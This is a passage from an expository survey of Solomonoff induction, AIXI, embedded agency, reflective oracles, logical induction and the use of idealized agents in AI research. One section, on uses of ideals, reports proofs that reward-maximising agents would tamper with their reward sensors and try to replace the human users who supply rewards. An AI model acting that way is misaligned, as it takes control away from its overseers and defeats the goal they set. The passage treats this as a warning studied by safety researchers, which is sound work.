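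Because the programs have to stop in practice, Grau-Moya and colleagues limited them to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. They proved that as the limits on program length, running time and output grow, the distribution of the data converges on Solomonoff's prior. They also proved that one can sample some kinds of program more often without losing universality. Doing this in their programming language produced 137 times as many "interesting" programs. For a network to converge too, it must be able to represent the distribution, and training must find the right parameters. They call these assumptions unrealistic.

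They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on three sources of data:

- *Suffix trees.* Context-tree weighting gives the best possible predictions here. On sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) matched it, and the largest LSTM, an older type that reads one symbol at a time, came close.
- *Fifteen algorithmic tasks*, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. The largest transformer did best.
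- *Random programs.* Larger networks did better, and all networks had a lower loss than a benchmark calculated from a shortened version of the program that produced each sequence.

The benchmark in the last test is easier to beat than Solomonoff's prior would be, because it uses the probability of a single program, while the prior adds up the probabilities of all the programs that print the same sequence. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the benchmark a loose bound, though they note that the networks never saw the programs. Nobody can calculate the exact gap between the networks and Solomonoff induction.

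Networks trained on random programs also did somewhat better than chance on the other two sources, so they had learned some patterns that apply more widely. However, transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, whereas a universal predictor should improve as it sees more data. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction, which no computable predictor can have.

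### How much a small error can cost

Real training always leaves some error. Li and Teng (2026), in their October preprint *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds despite this error. They report that Genewein and other members of the same group had called this an important open problem earlier that year.

Suppose a predictor's expected total loss on its training mixture is η bits above the minimum. Averaged over environments with the training weights, its extra squared error is at most about 0.69 × η. But in one particular environment of weight w, the extra error can be as large as a constant times η/w. Li and Teng prove this by spoiling a perfect predictor in a place where it hardly affects the average:

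1. Take an environment that always prints the same sequence and has a weight of about one in a million. Choose an opening stretch of the sequence that is about equally rare in the training mixture.
2. Copy the ideal predictor, except that after this opening the copy gives both possible bits a probability of 50% for the next 10,000 steps.
3. Only one training sequence in a million starts this way, and each spoiled prediction costs at most one bit. The average cost is therefore at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits.
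4. In the chosen environment, however, the copy guesses blindly 10,000 times. Its total squared error is at least 5,000, whereas the ideal predictor's is below 14.

For a universal prior, the penalty can grow like η × 2^K, where K is the complexity of the environment. A network can therefore have an excellent average score and still do very badly on a rare task. The theorem does not show that ordinary training produces such errors, because Li and Teng deliberately placed them where they would do the most harm.

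They also show that more training on a neglected kind of task improves the guarantee. If a fraction λ of the training data comes from those tasks, the extra error averaged over them is at most of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the tasks were originally. Switching to another universal machine after training can weaken the guarantee. If the two machines' complexities differ by up to 20 bits, the bound on the part of the error due to η can grow by a factor of 4^20, or about a trillion.

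### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Large language models also learn by predicting the next symbol, and they can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in their input. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that this ability could be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Researchers have offered compression results, evidence of a preference for simplicity, and formal arguments in support of this idea.

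A predictor that gives the next symbol a probability q can be used to store that symbol in about −log₂(q) bits, so better predictions make smaller files. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text. It compressed pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format, and speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a standard audio format.

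This shows that a model trained on text can find patterns in quite different data. But the percentages don't include the size of the model, which is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program that produces the data, so by that standard Chinchilla's compressed version of a one-gigabyte file would be about 140 times larger than the original.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) applies compression more directly, using a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor on ARC-AGI puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. A short description of a puzzle gives only an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity.

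The second kind of evidence concerns which patterns networks are biased towards. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that real data and neural networks are both biased towards low complexity, and found that even language models with random parameters tend to produce simple sequences. Chris Mingard and colleagues set the parameters of small networks at random and recorded which function of true/false inputs each network computed. As Sterkenburg explains, the probability of a function was roughly 2^(−C), where C is the function's complexity as measured by Lempel-Ziv, a common compression method based on finding repeated patterns.

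That formula resembles Solomonoff's, but Lempel-Ziv complexity can be very different from Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can print the first billion binary digits of π, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but Lempel-Ziv can barely compress them because they look random. Sterkenburg adds that every predictor favours sequences that are short in *some* code, so a preference for simplicity does not by itself connect a network to Solomonoff's prior. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly objects that a model can predict text very well without weighting all programs by their length.

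Neither objection invalidates the experiments. A preference for patterns that Lempel-Ziv can find may help explain why networks learn so well from real data, which are full of repetition. The preference would then be an inductive bias that suits certain data rather than a universal one.

Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, hypothesize that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method. Wan and Mei (2025) go further and claim to prove that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. They interpret reducing the loss as shortening a program.

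A proof of convergence shows what would happen if the model, the data and the training time all grew without limit. It gives no information about a particular trained model unless it also establishes how close that model is to the limit. The limit also depends on the data. Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks would converge on Solomonoff's prior because random programs produced their training data. A language model trained in the same way on human writing would converge on the distribution of that writing.

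Sterkenburg points out that "approximates Solomonoff induction" can be an empty description. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine that, within some finite limits, runs only that predictor, so the predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on this machine. To make a substantial claim, one would have to fix the machine beforehand and state the size of the error. Li and Teng's η measures the error, but nobody can calculate it for a real language model and a universal prior, because the prior is uncomputable.

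If standard assumptions in cryptography are correct, Solomonoff induction and language models must behave very differently on some sequences. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a secret key into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose the generator and a 128-bit key together take 1,128 bits. Solomonoff induction would make fewer than about 780 errors, apart from a constant that depends on the universal machine, however long the sequence. If the generator is secure, no program that runs in a feasible time can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, including any language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers.

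## Ideal agents that cannot model themselves

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Any agent we build will be part of the world it acts in, but AIXI is not. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, but AIXI is not a program, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world in which something computes AIXI's choices. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

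The mismatch is harmless in some cases. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input, so they don't have to predict those actions. If everything outside the agent is computable, and nothing outside can change how the agent chooses, one of AIXI's hypotheses is exactly right. The mismatch causes problems when the world can damage the agent or contains another agent like it.

### The anvil

In a well-known example, AIXI controls a robot and drops an anvil on the robot's head to see what happens, because it does not model the head as containing the computer that chooses its actions.

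This slightly understates what AIXI can model. One of its hypotheses can describe the robot's body, with the chosen actions arriving at the wires that lead to the motors. If an anvil would crush those wires, this hypothesis predicts that later actions will have no effect, so AIXI has a reason to keep the anvil away. But the hypothesis leaves out the processor on the other side of the wires.

Suppose the robot has ten steps left, and at each step it can pull a good lever that gives a reward of 0.5 or a bad one that gives none. It can also spend one step opening a box that gives a reward of 0.6 but shocks the processor, making it choose the bad lever from then on. Pulling the good lever ten times gives a total reward of 5. If AIXI expects the levers to keep working, it values opening the box at 0.6 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.1, because expectimax calculates values as if the agent will choose the best action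 at every later step. AIXI therefore opens the box and gets a total reward of 0.6.

AIXI would leave the box alone if it believed that the levers stop giving reward once the box is open. This false belief would protect the robot. Evidence about the real danger doesn't help, because AIXI treats its past actions as given and never tries to explain them. Even if it had made bad choices after an earlier, milder shock, it would not learn from them that shocks affect its choices.

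### The grain of truth problem

Suppose two AIXI agents play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. To predict the game, each agent needs a hypothesis that includes the other. But exact AIXI is uncomputable, so in general neither agent has such a hypothesis.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who repeat a known game forever. They proved that if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others use, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. They called this positive probability a "grain of truth". The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies for players who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using.

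Small classes with this property are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A Bayesian player who believes the opponent uses one of these strategies will cooperate until the opponent's defection seems close enough, then defect first, so the player's own strategy is also in the class. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best strategy may no longer be in the class. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

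Without a grain of truth, some of the guarantees for Solomonoff induction and AIXI no longer hold, including the bound on prediction errors, which assumes a computable environment. The bound on loss relative to the best program among the hypotheses still holds, because it applies to any data, but even that program may predict poorly when the opponent is another AIXI. Two AIXI agents whose dogmatic priors make them do nothing would predict each other perfectly, but there is no such guarantee for other priors in general.

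### Reflective oracles

Giving both players a halting oracle would not solve the problem, because a machine with one can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, another machine that has a halting oracle too. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point this out in *Reflective Oracles* and design a different oracle, which answers questions about machines that can consult it.

A query consists of a machine M, which may toss coins and consult the oracle, and a fraction p. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M always outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

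- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

Now consider a machine L that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then does the opposite. It outputs 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, as in the proof of the halting theorem. A random answer avoids the contradiction:

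| Chance that the oracle answers "yes" | Chance that L outputs 1 | Answer required by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Always "no" |
| 70% | 30% | Always "no" |
| 50% | 50% | Either |
| 20% | 80% | Always "yes" |
| 0% | 100% | Always "yes" |

Only the middle row is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss. For the same query about L with other values of p, the oracle answers "yes" at p = 0.49 and "no" at p = 0.51, and a machine can narrow this range arbitrarily far with further queries. But no finite number of queries can establish that the probability is exactly one half.

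The same oracle has to be consistent for all machines at once, including machines that ask about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by a fixed-point argument:

1. Describe a candidate oracle by two infinite lists. One gives the chance of a "yes" to each query, and the other gives each machine's supposed chance of outputting 1.
2. Define which updates of these lists are permitted. The new chance of a "yes" must be 100% if the machine's listed chance is above p and 0% if it is below, and can be anything in between if the two are equal. A machine's new chance comes from following it for one step. If the step is a coin toss or a query, the new chance is the average over the possible results.
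3. If a candidate is one of its own permitted updates, its answers obey the rules, so it is a reflective oracle.
4. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a candidate exists. The theorem requires, among other things, that any mixture of two permitted updates is also permitted. This is where random answers are needed.

For L alone, we can draw the argument as a graph, with the oracle's current chance of answering "yes" on the horizontal axis and the permitted update on the vertical axis. The graph stays at 100% until the current chance reaches one half, drops straight down, and continues at 0%. The vertical drop crosses the diagonal, the line where the update equals the current chance. If the oracle could only answer "yes" or "no" with certainty, the graph would have no points between 100% and 0%, so it would not cross the diagonal.

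A machine may also run forever without output. The oracle can then assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 in any consistent way. This is why asking the oracle about outputs need not solve the halting problem. Suppose a machine runs some program and outputs 1 if the program halts. If the program never halts, the oracle may still treat the machine as outputting 1, so a "yes" doesn't establish that the program halts.

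### A class that contains its own best agents

Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to solve the grain of truth problem for a very large class. To keep the explanation short, suppose there are two actions, α and β:

1. List all machines that can toss coins and consult one fixed reflective oracle. Each defines an environment, and the oracle fills in any missing probability. The list includes every computable environment.
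2. Form a weighted mixture of all these environments, as AIXI does with programs. A machine with the oracle can generate a completed version of this mixture, so the mixture is on the list too.
3. To choose an action, build a machine that outputs 1 with probability (value of α − value of β + 1)/2, where the values are expected future rewards between 0 and 1. Ask the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, and take α if it answers "yes" and β if it answers "no".
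4. The resulting agent is a machine with access to the oracle. Any computable world with several of these agents in it is therefore on the list, as seen by each of them.

If α is worth 0.8 and β 0.5, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.65 and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is optimal. The agent therefore never has to recognise an exact tie, the task that makes exact AIXI so hard to compute.

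In matching pennies, this random choice between equal options produces the equilibrium. If one player favoured heads, the other would have a single best reply, and the first player would no longer want to favour heads. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that in one-off games, players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that makes them play it.

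The fixed-point proof does not show how to construct the oracle. Leike and colleagues described a search that converges to a reflective oracle, which shows that at least one is limit computable. At stage k, the search assigns rounded answers to the first k queries and checks them by running the machines involved for k steps. If the answers are consistent, it refines them and adds another query. If no extension is consistent, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each stage has finitely many options, and the existence proof guarantees that some path continues forever, so every answer eventually settles. With this oracle, the agents are also limit computable.

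However, an agent with a grain of truth can still play badly when it doesn't know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads, so they win two thirds and one third of the rounds. Each could easily do better, but dogmatic priors can make both continue forever. If the agents instead use Thompson sampling, which makes them explore, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of its best reply approaches 100%. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents start out unaware that there are other players.

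### What the 2025 work added

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) returned to Kalai and Lehrer's original question, about purely Bayesian players in a known, repeated game. The 2016 paper had claimed that its class settled this case, but gave no full proof. Wyeth and colleagues constructed a suitable class of strategies, including a mixture that gives weight to every strategy in the class, and proved that players who start from this mixture approach an equilibrium. They also found that, contrary to the 2016 paper, the players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

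Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar had proved that no class of strategies can meet a certain set of reasonable conditions. One condition is, roughly, that for every strategy that chooses at random, the class contains a deterministic strategy that always picks one of the random strategy's likely actions. The new class breaks this condition because it contains a strategy that uses the oracle to differ from each deterministic strategy at some step.

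An earlier theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young presents a different obstacle. If someone changes the payoffs of matching pennies by tiny random amounts, a rational player almost never values heads and tails exactly equally, so it almost never has a reason to randomise. The players then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. This removes the contradiction but makes convergence depend on a very finely adjusted oracle.

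All players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say that this is hard to justify for real players, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. An agent that uses an oracle only to model itself and its surroundings avoids this problem.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective oracles allow the agent's world to contain the agent, but step 3 above still assumes that the agent will choose well in future. In the box example, it could therefore make the same mistake as AIXI. To avoid this mistake, an agent has to predict its own future actions.

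Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It chooses only its next action and uses the second mixture to predict its later actions. If it gave a 90% probability to always choosing the bad lever after a shock, it would value opening the box at 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 1.05, and would pull the good lever instead. Catt and colleagues had to assume that the agent's real policy was among its hypotheses about itself. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a version for which this is true.

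Self-AIXI's prior treats the agent and the environment as independent. Wyeth and Hutter examined a more direct approach, "joint AIXI", which applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of actions and percepts, so that a single program can explain both. Joint AIXI is still uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include the process that generates its actions, and this can make its predictions of the environment unreliable. In the simplest case, the environment repeats each action back to the agent, a pattern that a person would spot at once. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this pattern.

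The sequence was chosen to be as unhelpful as possible, and joint AIXI might never produce it. If the predicted probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI's predictions provably converge in every deterministic computable environment that never stops, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem.

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues combined joint prediction with reflective oracles in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of their agents' hypotheses is a whole universe that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The hypothesis class contains every computable universe and the universes in which these agents live, so the agents have a grain of truth and can form consistent predictions of one another.

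Because one universe generates everything, an agent's action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If an agent believes its copy will match its choice with probability q, its expected payoff is 2q for cooperating and 3 − 2q for defecting, so cooperating is better if q is above 75%. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a universal prior always assumes some similarity between the agent and its environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description.

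This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory's recommendations are based only on the effects of an action. Neither copy's choice causes the other's, so it recommends defecting. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and making an agent part of its world does not settle the disagreement. Fallenstein and colleagues used causal decision theory for their agents, which can also be parts of the world they model.

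### Logical induction

Reflective oracles remove a limit on what an ideal agent can model, but they don't reduce the computation it needs. A real agent also has to be uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows, such as the output of a program it has no time to run. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because anything that follows logically from a belief with probability 1 must also have probability 1.

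In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a computable way to assign such probabilities. They imagine a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, so its price, between 0 and 1, works as a probability. Each day a theorem prover publishes more theorems, and traders buy and sell. A trader is any strategy that is computable in polynomial time and whose orders change continuously with the prices.

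A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A value is possible if it is consistent with the theorems published so far. The market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no trader exploits it. For example, if the market kept pricing provable sentences of some easily recognised kind at 60 cents, a trader could buy them, wait for the proofs, and make 40 cents on each.

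An algorithm can set prices that meet the criterion:

1. On day n, take the first n traders from a list of all of them. Give each a limited budget, so that the budgets of all traders have a finite total, and scale back any trader who might lose more than its budget.
2. Combine their orders into those of a single large trader.
3. Search for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars from that day's orders, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

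Another fixed-point argument shows that such prices exist, because the orders change continuously with the prices. The large trader's total gain over all days is at most one dollar, so no trader in the list can make unlimited profits. The algorithm is computable because each day involves only finitely many traders and sentences, and approximate prices are good enough. It never has to determine whether a sentence will eventually be proved.

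The criterion has consequences for both provable and undecided sentences:

- The price of every sentence converges. It approaches 1 if the sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. If the axioms settle neither, the price approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a fast program lists sentences that are all provable, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs take far longer to find.
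- If no trader can find a pattern in some very distant digits of π, the price of the claim that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%.
- If a fast program lists programs that never halt, the market learns not to expect the nth one to halt within f(n) steps, for any computable f, however fast it grows.
- For sentences that amount to "today's price of this sentence is below one half", the price approaches one half.

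The last case resembles the machine L, except that a price replaces the oracle's random answer. None of this decides undecidable questions, because the final prices are only limit computable.

The search for prices takes an enormous amount of computation. If the traders deal in 30 sentences and prices are in whole cents, there are more than 10^60 combinations, and later days need more sentences and finer prices. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so a market could set absurd prices for its first billion days and still meet the criterion. Finally, the market supplies only probabilities, and an agent also needs a way to choose actions.

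### What remains for an agent smaller than its world

Fallenstein and colleagues hoped that ideal embedded agents would help separate the difficulties caused by limited computing power from those caused by being part of the world. Results since then allow a rough division.

AIXI's hypotheses exclude AIXI itself because it is uncomputable. Reflective oracles fix this by putting the agent and its hypotheses at the same level of computability, and Wyeth and Hutter consider the resulting agent an underappreciated approach to embeddedness. But they call its unlimited use of computation a serious limitation, and say it is unclear how it would treat the possibility of improving itself.

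A similar mismatch arises between ordinary programs. Suppose an agent considers a thousand possible opponents, each of which takes up to a million steps per move. Running them all takes up to a billion steps, so neither the agent nor a copy of it is among the opponents it considers. A shortcut can narrow this gap in running time, as context-tree weighting does for suffix trees. But by the diagonal argument, every deterministic predictor fails on some program that is only slightly slower than the predictor.

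Memory imposes a limit too. If a world has 1,000 bits of state and the agent in it has 100, each state of the agent's memory has to stand for 2^900 states of the world on average. An oracle for predicting programs doesn't change this, because the agent still has nowhere to store a complete description of the world. It has to use a simplified model, and the true world will usually not be among its hypotheses. Logical induction addresses part of this problem by allowing reasonable beliefs about unfinished calculations. But the simulated market that produces those beliefs takes far longer to run than the traders it is designed to withstand, so it too needs more resources than the things it can handle.

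The anvil problem doesn't depend on an agent's being uncomputable or on its size. MC-AIXI-CTW is computable, but it also plans as if its future choices will always come from the same intact planner. An agent with plenty of memory could still make this mistake if its model leaves out the process that chooses its actions. Predicting those actions doesn't require an oracle. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AI agents built on large pretrained models already predict their own actions and percepts with a single model.

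## Uncomputable ideals as reference points for research

Researchers study ideal agents because a design that nobody can run may still make a problem precise. In this method, called unbounded analysis, they work out what a program would do with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky (2015), a writer on AI safety, compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics. The sphere is unrealistic, but people who can't picture it won't understand the more complicated cases.

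### The chess analogy

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a person must be hidden inside the Mechanical Turk, a famous chess-playing automaton. He was right, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas the next position in chess depends on what the opponent decides to do.

Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess answered Poe's puzzle. In principle, a program can examine every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of every possible game, then work backwards to find the best move. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Since no computer could finish it, Shannon also described weaker programs that look a few moves ahead and judge the resulting positions, partly by counting pieces. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world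 champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Supporters of unbounded analysis conclude that a solution that assumes unlimited computing may come decades before a practical one. But they also think that anyone who can't describe a program that would solve a problem, even on an unlimited computer, is confused about what solving it involves, as Poe was.

Shannon's ideal also gave later programmers a procedure to speed up. For example, alpha-beta pruning finds the same move as a complete search to the same depth, but skips positions that can't affect the choice. Suppose a player has found a move that secures a draw and is examining a second one. If one reply to the second move wins for the opponent, the player can reject that move without looking at the other replies. With 30 legal moves in every position, a complete search eight moves deep (counting each side's moves separately) reaches about 656 billion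 final positions. Alpha-beta pruning reaches about 1.6 million if it always examines the best moves first.

The claim about confusion rests partly on logic, since any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one. But people can find a working program without first describing an ideal one. Engineers trained neural networks to recognise dogs without a mathematical definition of a picture of a dog, and they still can't fully explain how the networks do it. The lack of an unbounded solution is therefore a reason to suspect confusion, but it doesn't rule out practical progress.

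Chess differs from AIXI in three ways that weaken the analogy between them. First, we can calculate an upper limit on the number of steps a perfect chess program would need, whereas AIXI is uncomputable, and even its nearly optimal version is only limit computable. Second, a chess position has one correct value, while AIXI's choices depend on its prior, and some priors make it behave absurdly. Third, programmers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, so they can compare a real program's moves with the ideal ones, but nobody has a comparable table of AIXI's actions.

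Like Shannon's search, AIXI is defined exactly enough for people to prove what it would do, including things its designers would not want.

### How an ideal can hide the problem

Assuming unlimited computing power makes it easy to assume away whatever made a problem hard, and a paper that was too easy to write may have done this. For example, an AI system building a successor that shares its goals could, with enough computing power, simulate each candidate exactly and approve one that behaves well. This works only for successors smaller than the system itself, which excludes the interesting case of a more capable successor.

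If unlimited computation removes a difficulty from a problem, researchers can restore it by adding a requirement. In this case, the system must be able to approve a successor without predicting its exact actions. For example, it might approve a successor that acts only after proving that the action is safe. To rely on those proofs, the first system has to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system can't in general prove this about a successor that uses the same axioms. This difficulty remains even if the system can search through all proofs, so the unbounded version of the problem is worth studying.

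An undefined term can also hide a difficulty. AIXI's formula does not account for the possibility that the agent's actions will damage its own processor. We could add a quantity R to the formula, "the expected utility of all effects on the agent's own processing". The formula would then look complete, but we would still have no way to calculate R, which was the original problem. Writing out the program, even one that no computer could run, helps to expose gaps like this. Other mistakes are harder to catch, because nobody can test such a program by running it.

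### Four uses of an ideal

**Defining the goal.** In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter extracted the essential features of well-known informal definitions of intelligence and formalized them as the measure Υ. They believe it captures machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense". AIXI with the same prior achieves the highest possible value of Υ.

Researchers can use an ideal agent to show that a design fails. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 0.6 for every step it spends cleaning. It could instead spend five steps rewiring the sensor that reports its reward, and then get a reward of 1 at every step without having to clean. Over 100 steps, cleaning brings 60 and rewiring brings 95. A robot that knows this and maximises reward will rewire the sensor.

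*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) describes several proofs about AIXI-like agents. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several types of these agents would take control of their own inputs. Daniel Dewey showed that such agents will generally find and modify whatever produces their rewards. If the rewards come from human users, the agents will try to replace the users with a more reliable mechanism.

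Giving these agents more computing power would not help, because they already choose the best action by their own standard. The designer has to change what they maximise. Hibbard proposed giving the agent some prior knowledge of its environment and a utility function defined over its internal model of that environment, so that a false sensor reading has no value in itself. Dewey proposed an agent that learns what people want, but its designers must specify what counts as evidence of what people want.

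The proofs are best read as a warning about what would happen if a system maximised reward and became capable enough to control its reward signal. They don't show that every real system will take control of that signal, because a weak agent may never discover how, and a system trained with rewards may not end up trying to maximise them.

**Suggesting algorithms.** *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, describes a learning rule that began as an attempt to scale AIXI down. The rule modifies temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate how much future reward to expect from each state. Suppose an agent using the standard method values its current state at 10, receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state it values at 12. With a discount factor of 0.9, this suggests a value of 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 for the first state. With a learning rate of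 0.1, the agent closes a tenth of the gap and raises its estimate to 10.18.

Programmers normally have to tune the learning rate by hand. Hutter and Legg derived a formula that sets it automatically for each change of state, based on how often and how recently the agent has visited the states involved. The new rule did better than the standard one in Legg's tests, although the advantage of one version was modest. But Legg says the final equations no longer look much like AIXI. They come from minimising a squared error, so they could have been found without knowing about AIXI.

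Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but in 2011 Legg and Joel Veness estimated a version of it by testing agents in randomly generated environments with a time limit. The result depends on the programming language that generates the environments, so a high score doesn't guarantee good performance on the tasks people care about.

In 2008, Legg wrote that attempts to turn the theory into practical methods had produced "a mere shadow" of it, and that the mainstream had adopted none of them. One agent could learn simple strategies, but only in games with two choices per player, and it looked only eight steps ahead. Legg thought the theory had so far been useful mainly as a mathematical tool for studying superintelligent machines. He hoped it would someday guide practical work, but he thought somebody might well discover a powerful prediction algorithm first, and theorists could then use its structure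 to define a better measure of complexity. The later development of large language models is closer to the path in which the algorithm comes first, since it relied mainly on experiments with neural networks.

### Does the ideal tell researchers what to do?

In 1997 Solomonoff suggested that his method of prediction could be a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg compares this with ideal epistemology, which studies standards of rationality that people might approach but could never fully meet. He separates the claim that machine learning *is* moving towards Solomonoff induction from the claim that it *should*.

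He thinks the first claim has little content, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation on some universal machine. Solomonoff may have inspired particular researchers, but that only concerns their motives.

The second claim is advice, and Sterkenburg objects that it's too vague to follow. There are infinitely many versions of Solomonoff's predictor, and the theory provides no reason to prefer any of them. It also provides no way to tell which approximations are better in the short term. For example, running every 20-bit program for a million steps takes about a trillion steps, and so does running every 30-bit program for a thousand steps. Both methods would approach the ideal if we kept raising their limits, but that isn't a reason to choose one over the other today.

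Sterkenburg thinks the only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible, which hardly requires Solomonoff's mathematics. In his view, arguing for a particular universal machine or approximation amounts to arguing for a particular inductive bias, and researchers would do better to ask directly which biases suit their data.

The advice to include many hypotheses may be more useful than it sounds, because adding hypotheses increases the bound on prediction loss only slightly, although it may take much more computing. By the loss bound for mixtures, a learner that gives equal weight to a thousand predictors loses at most about 10 bits more than the best of them, and one with a million predictors loses at most about 20 bits more. But this is a reason to use broad mixtures in general, not Solomonoff's in particular.

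Sterkenburg's criticism therefore seems right about choosing between practical learning methods. It doesn't affect the use of ideals to show that a design fails, because the proof about the reward signal doesn't require approximating AIXI.

### Wang's objection

The computer scientist Pei Wang thinks AIXI idealizes something other than intelligence. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, an intelligent system must have finite processing power, deal with new tasks that can arrive at any moment and have time limits, accept tasks and information that its designers didn't anticipate, and learn from experience. A program that always has enough time and knowledge for its tasks may be very useful, but Wang would say it is computing rather than thinking intelligently. AIXI is an extreme example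 because it in effect considers every possibility and picks the best.

Legg and Hutter rejected this kind of definition. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* quotes their view that adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if somebody invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines that used it were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

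Wang's definition requires a system to cope with shortages, and both the rat and the human do. The rat example shows that we don't usually score intelligence per gram of brain, but the definition doesn't require us to. Wang also points out that every intelligence test has a time limit, explicit or implicit.

Wang's definition has a problem too, because a system could meet it while achieving very little. An adjustment counts as adaptive if it makes sense given the system's past experience, even if it makes the system perform worse when conditions change. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agree that Wang has identified key elements of intelligence, but suggest adding some reference to what a system can do.

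Part of this dispute is about how to define intelligence, and Wang says he doesn't consider Legg and Hutter's definition wrong, only different from his own. His more important claim is that a system with limited resources doesn't necessarily become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. If so, studying the unlimited system could mislead us about the limited one.

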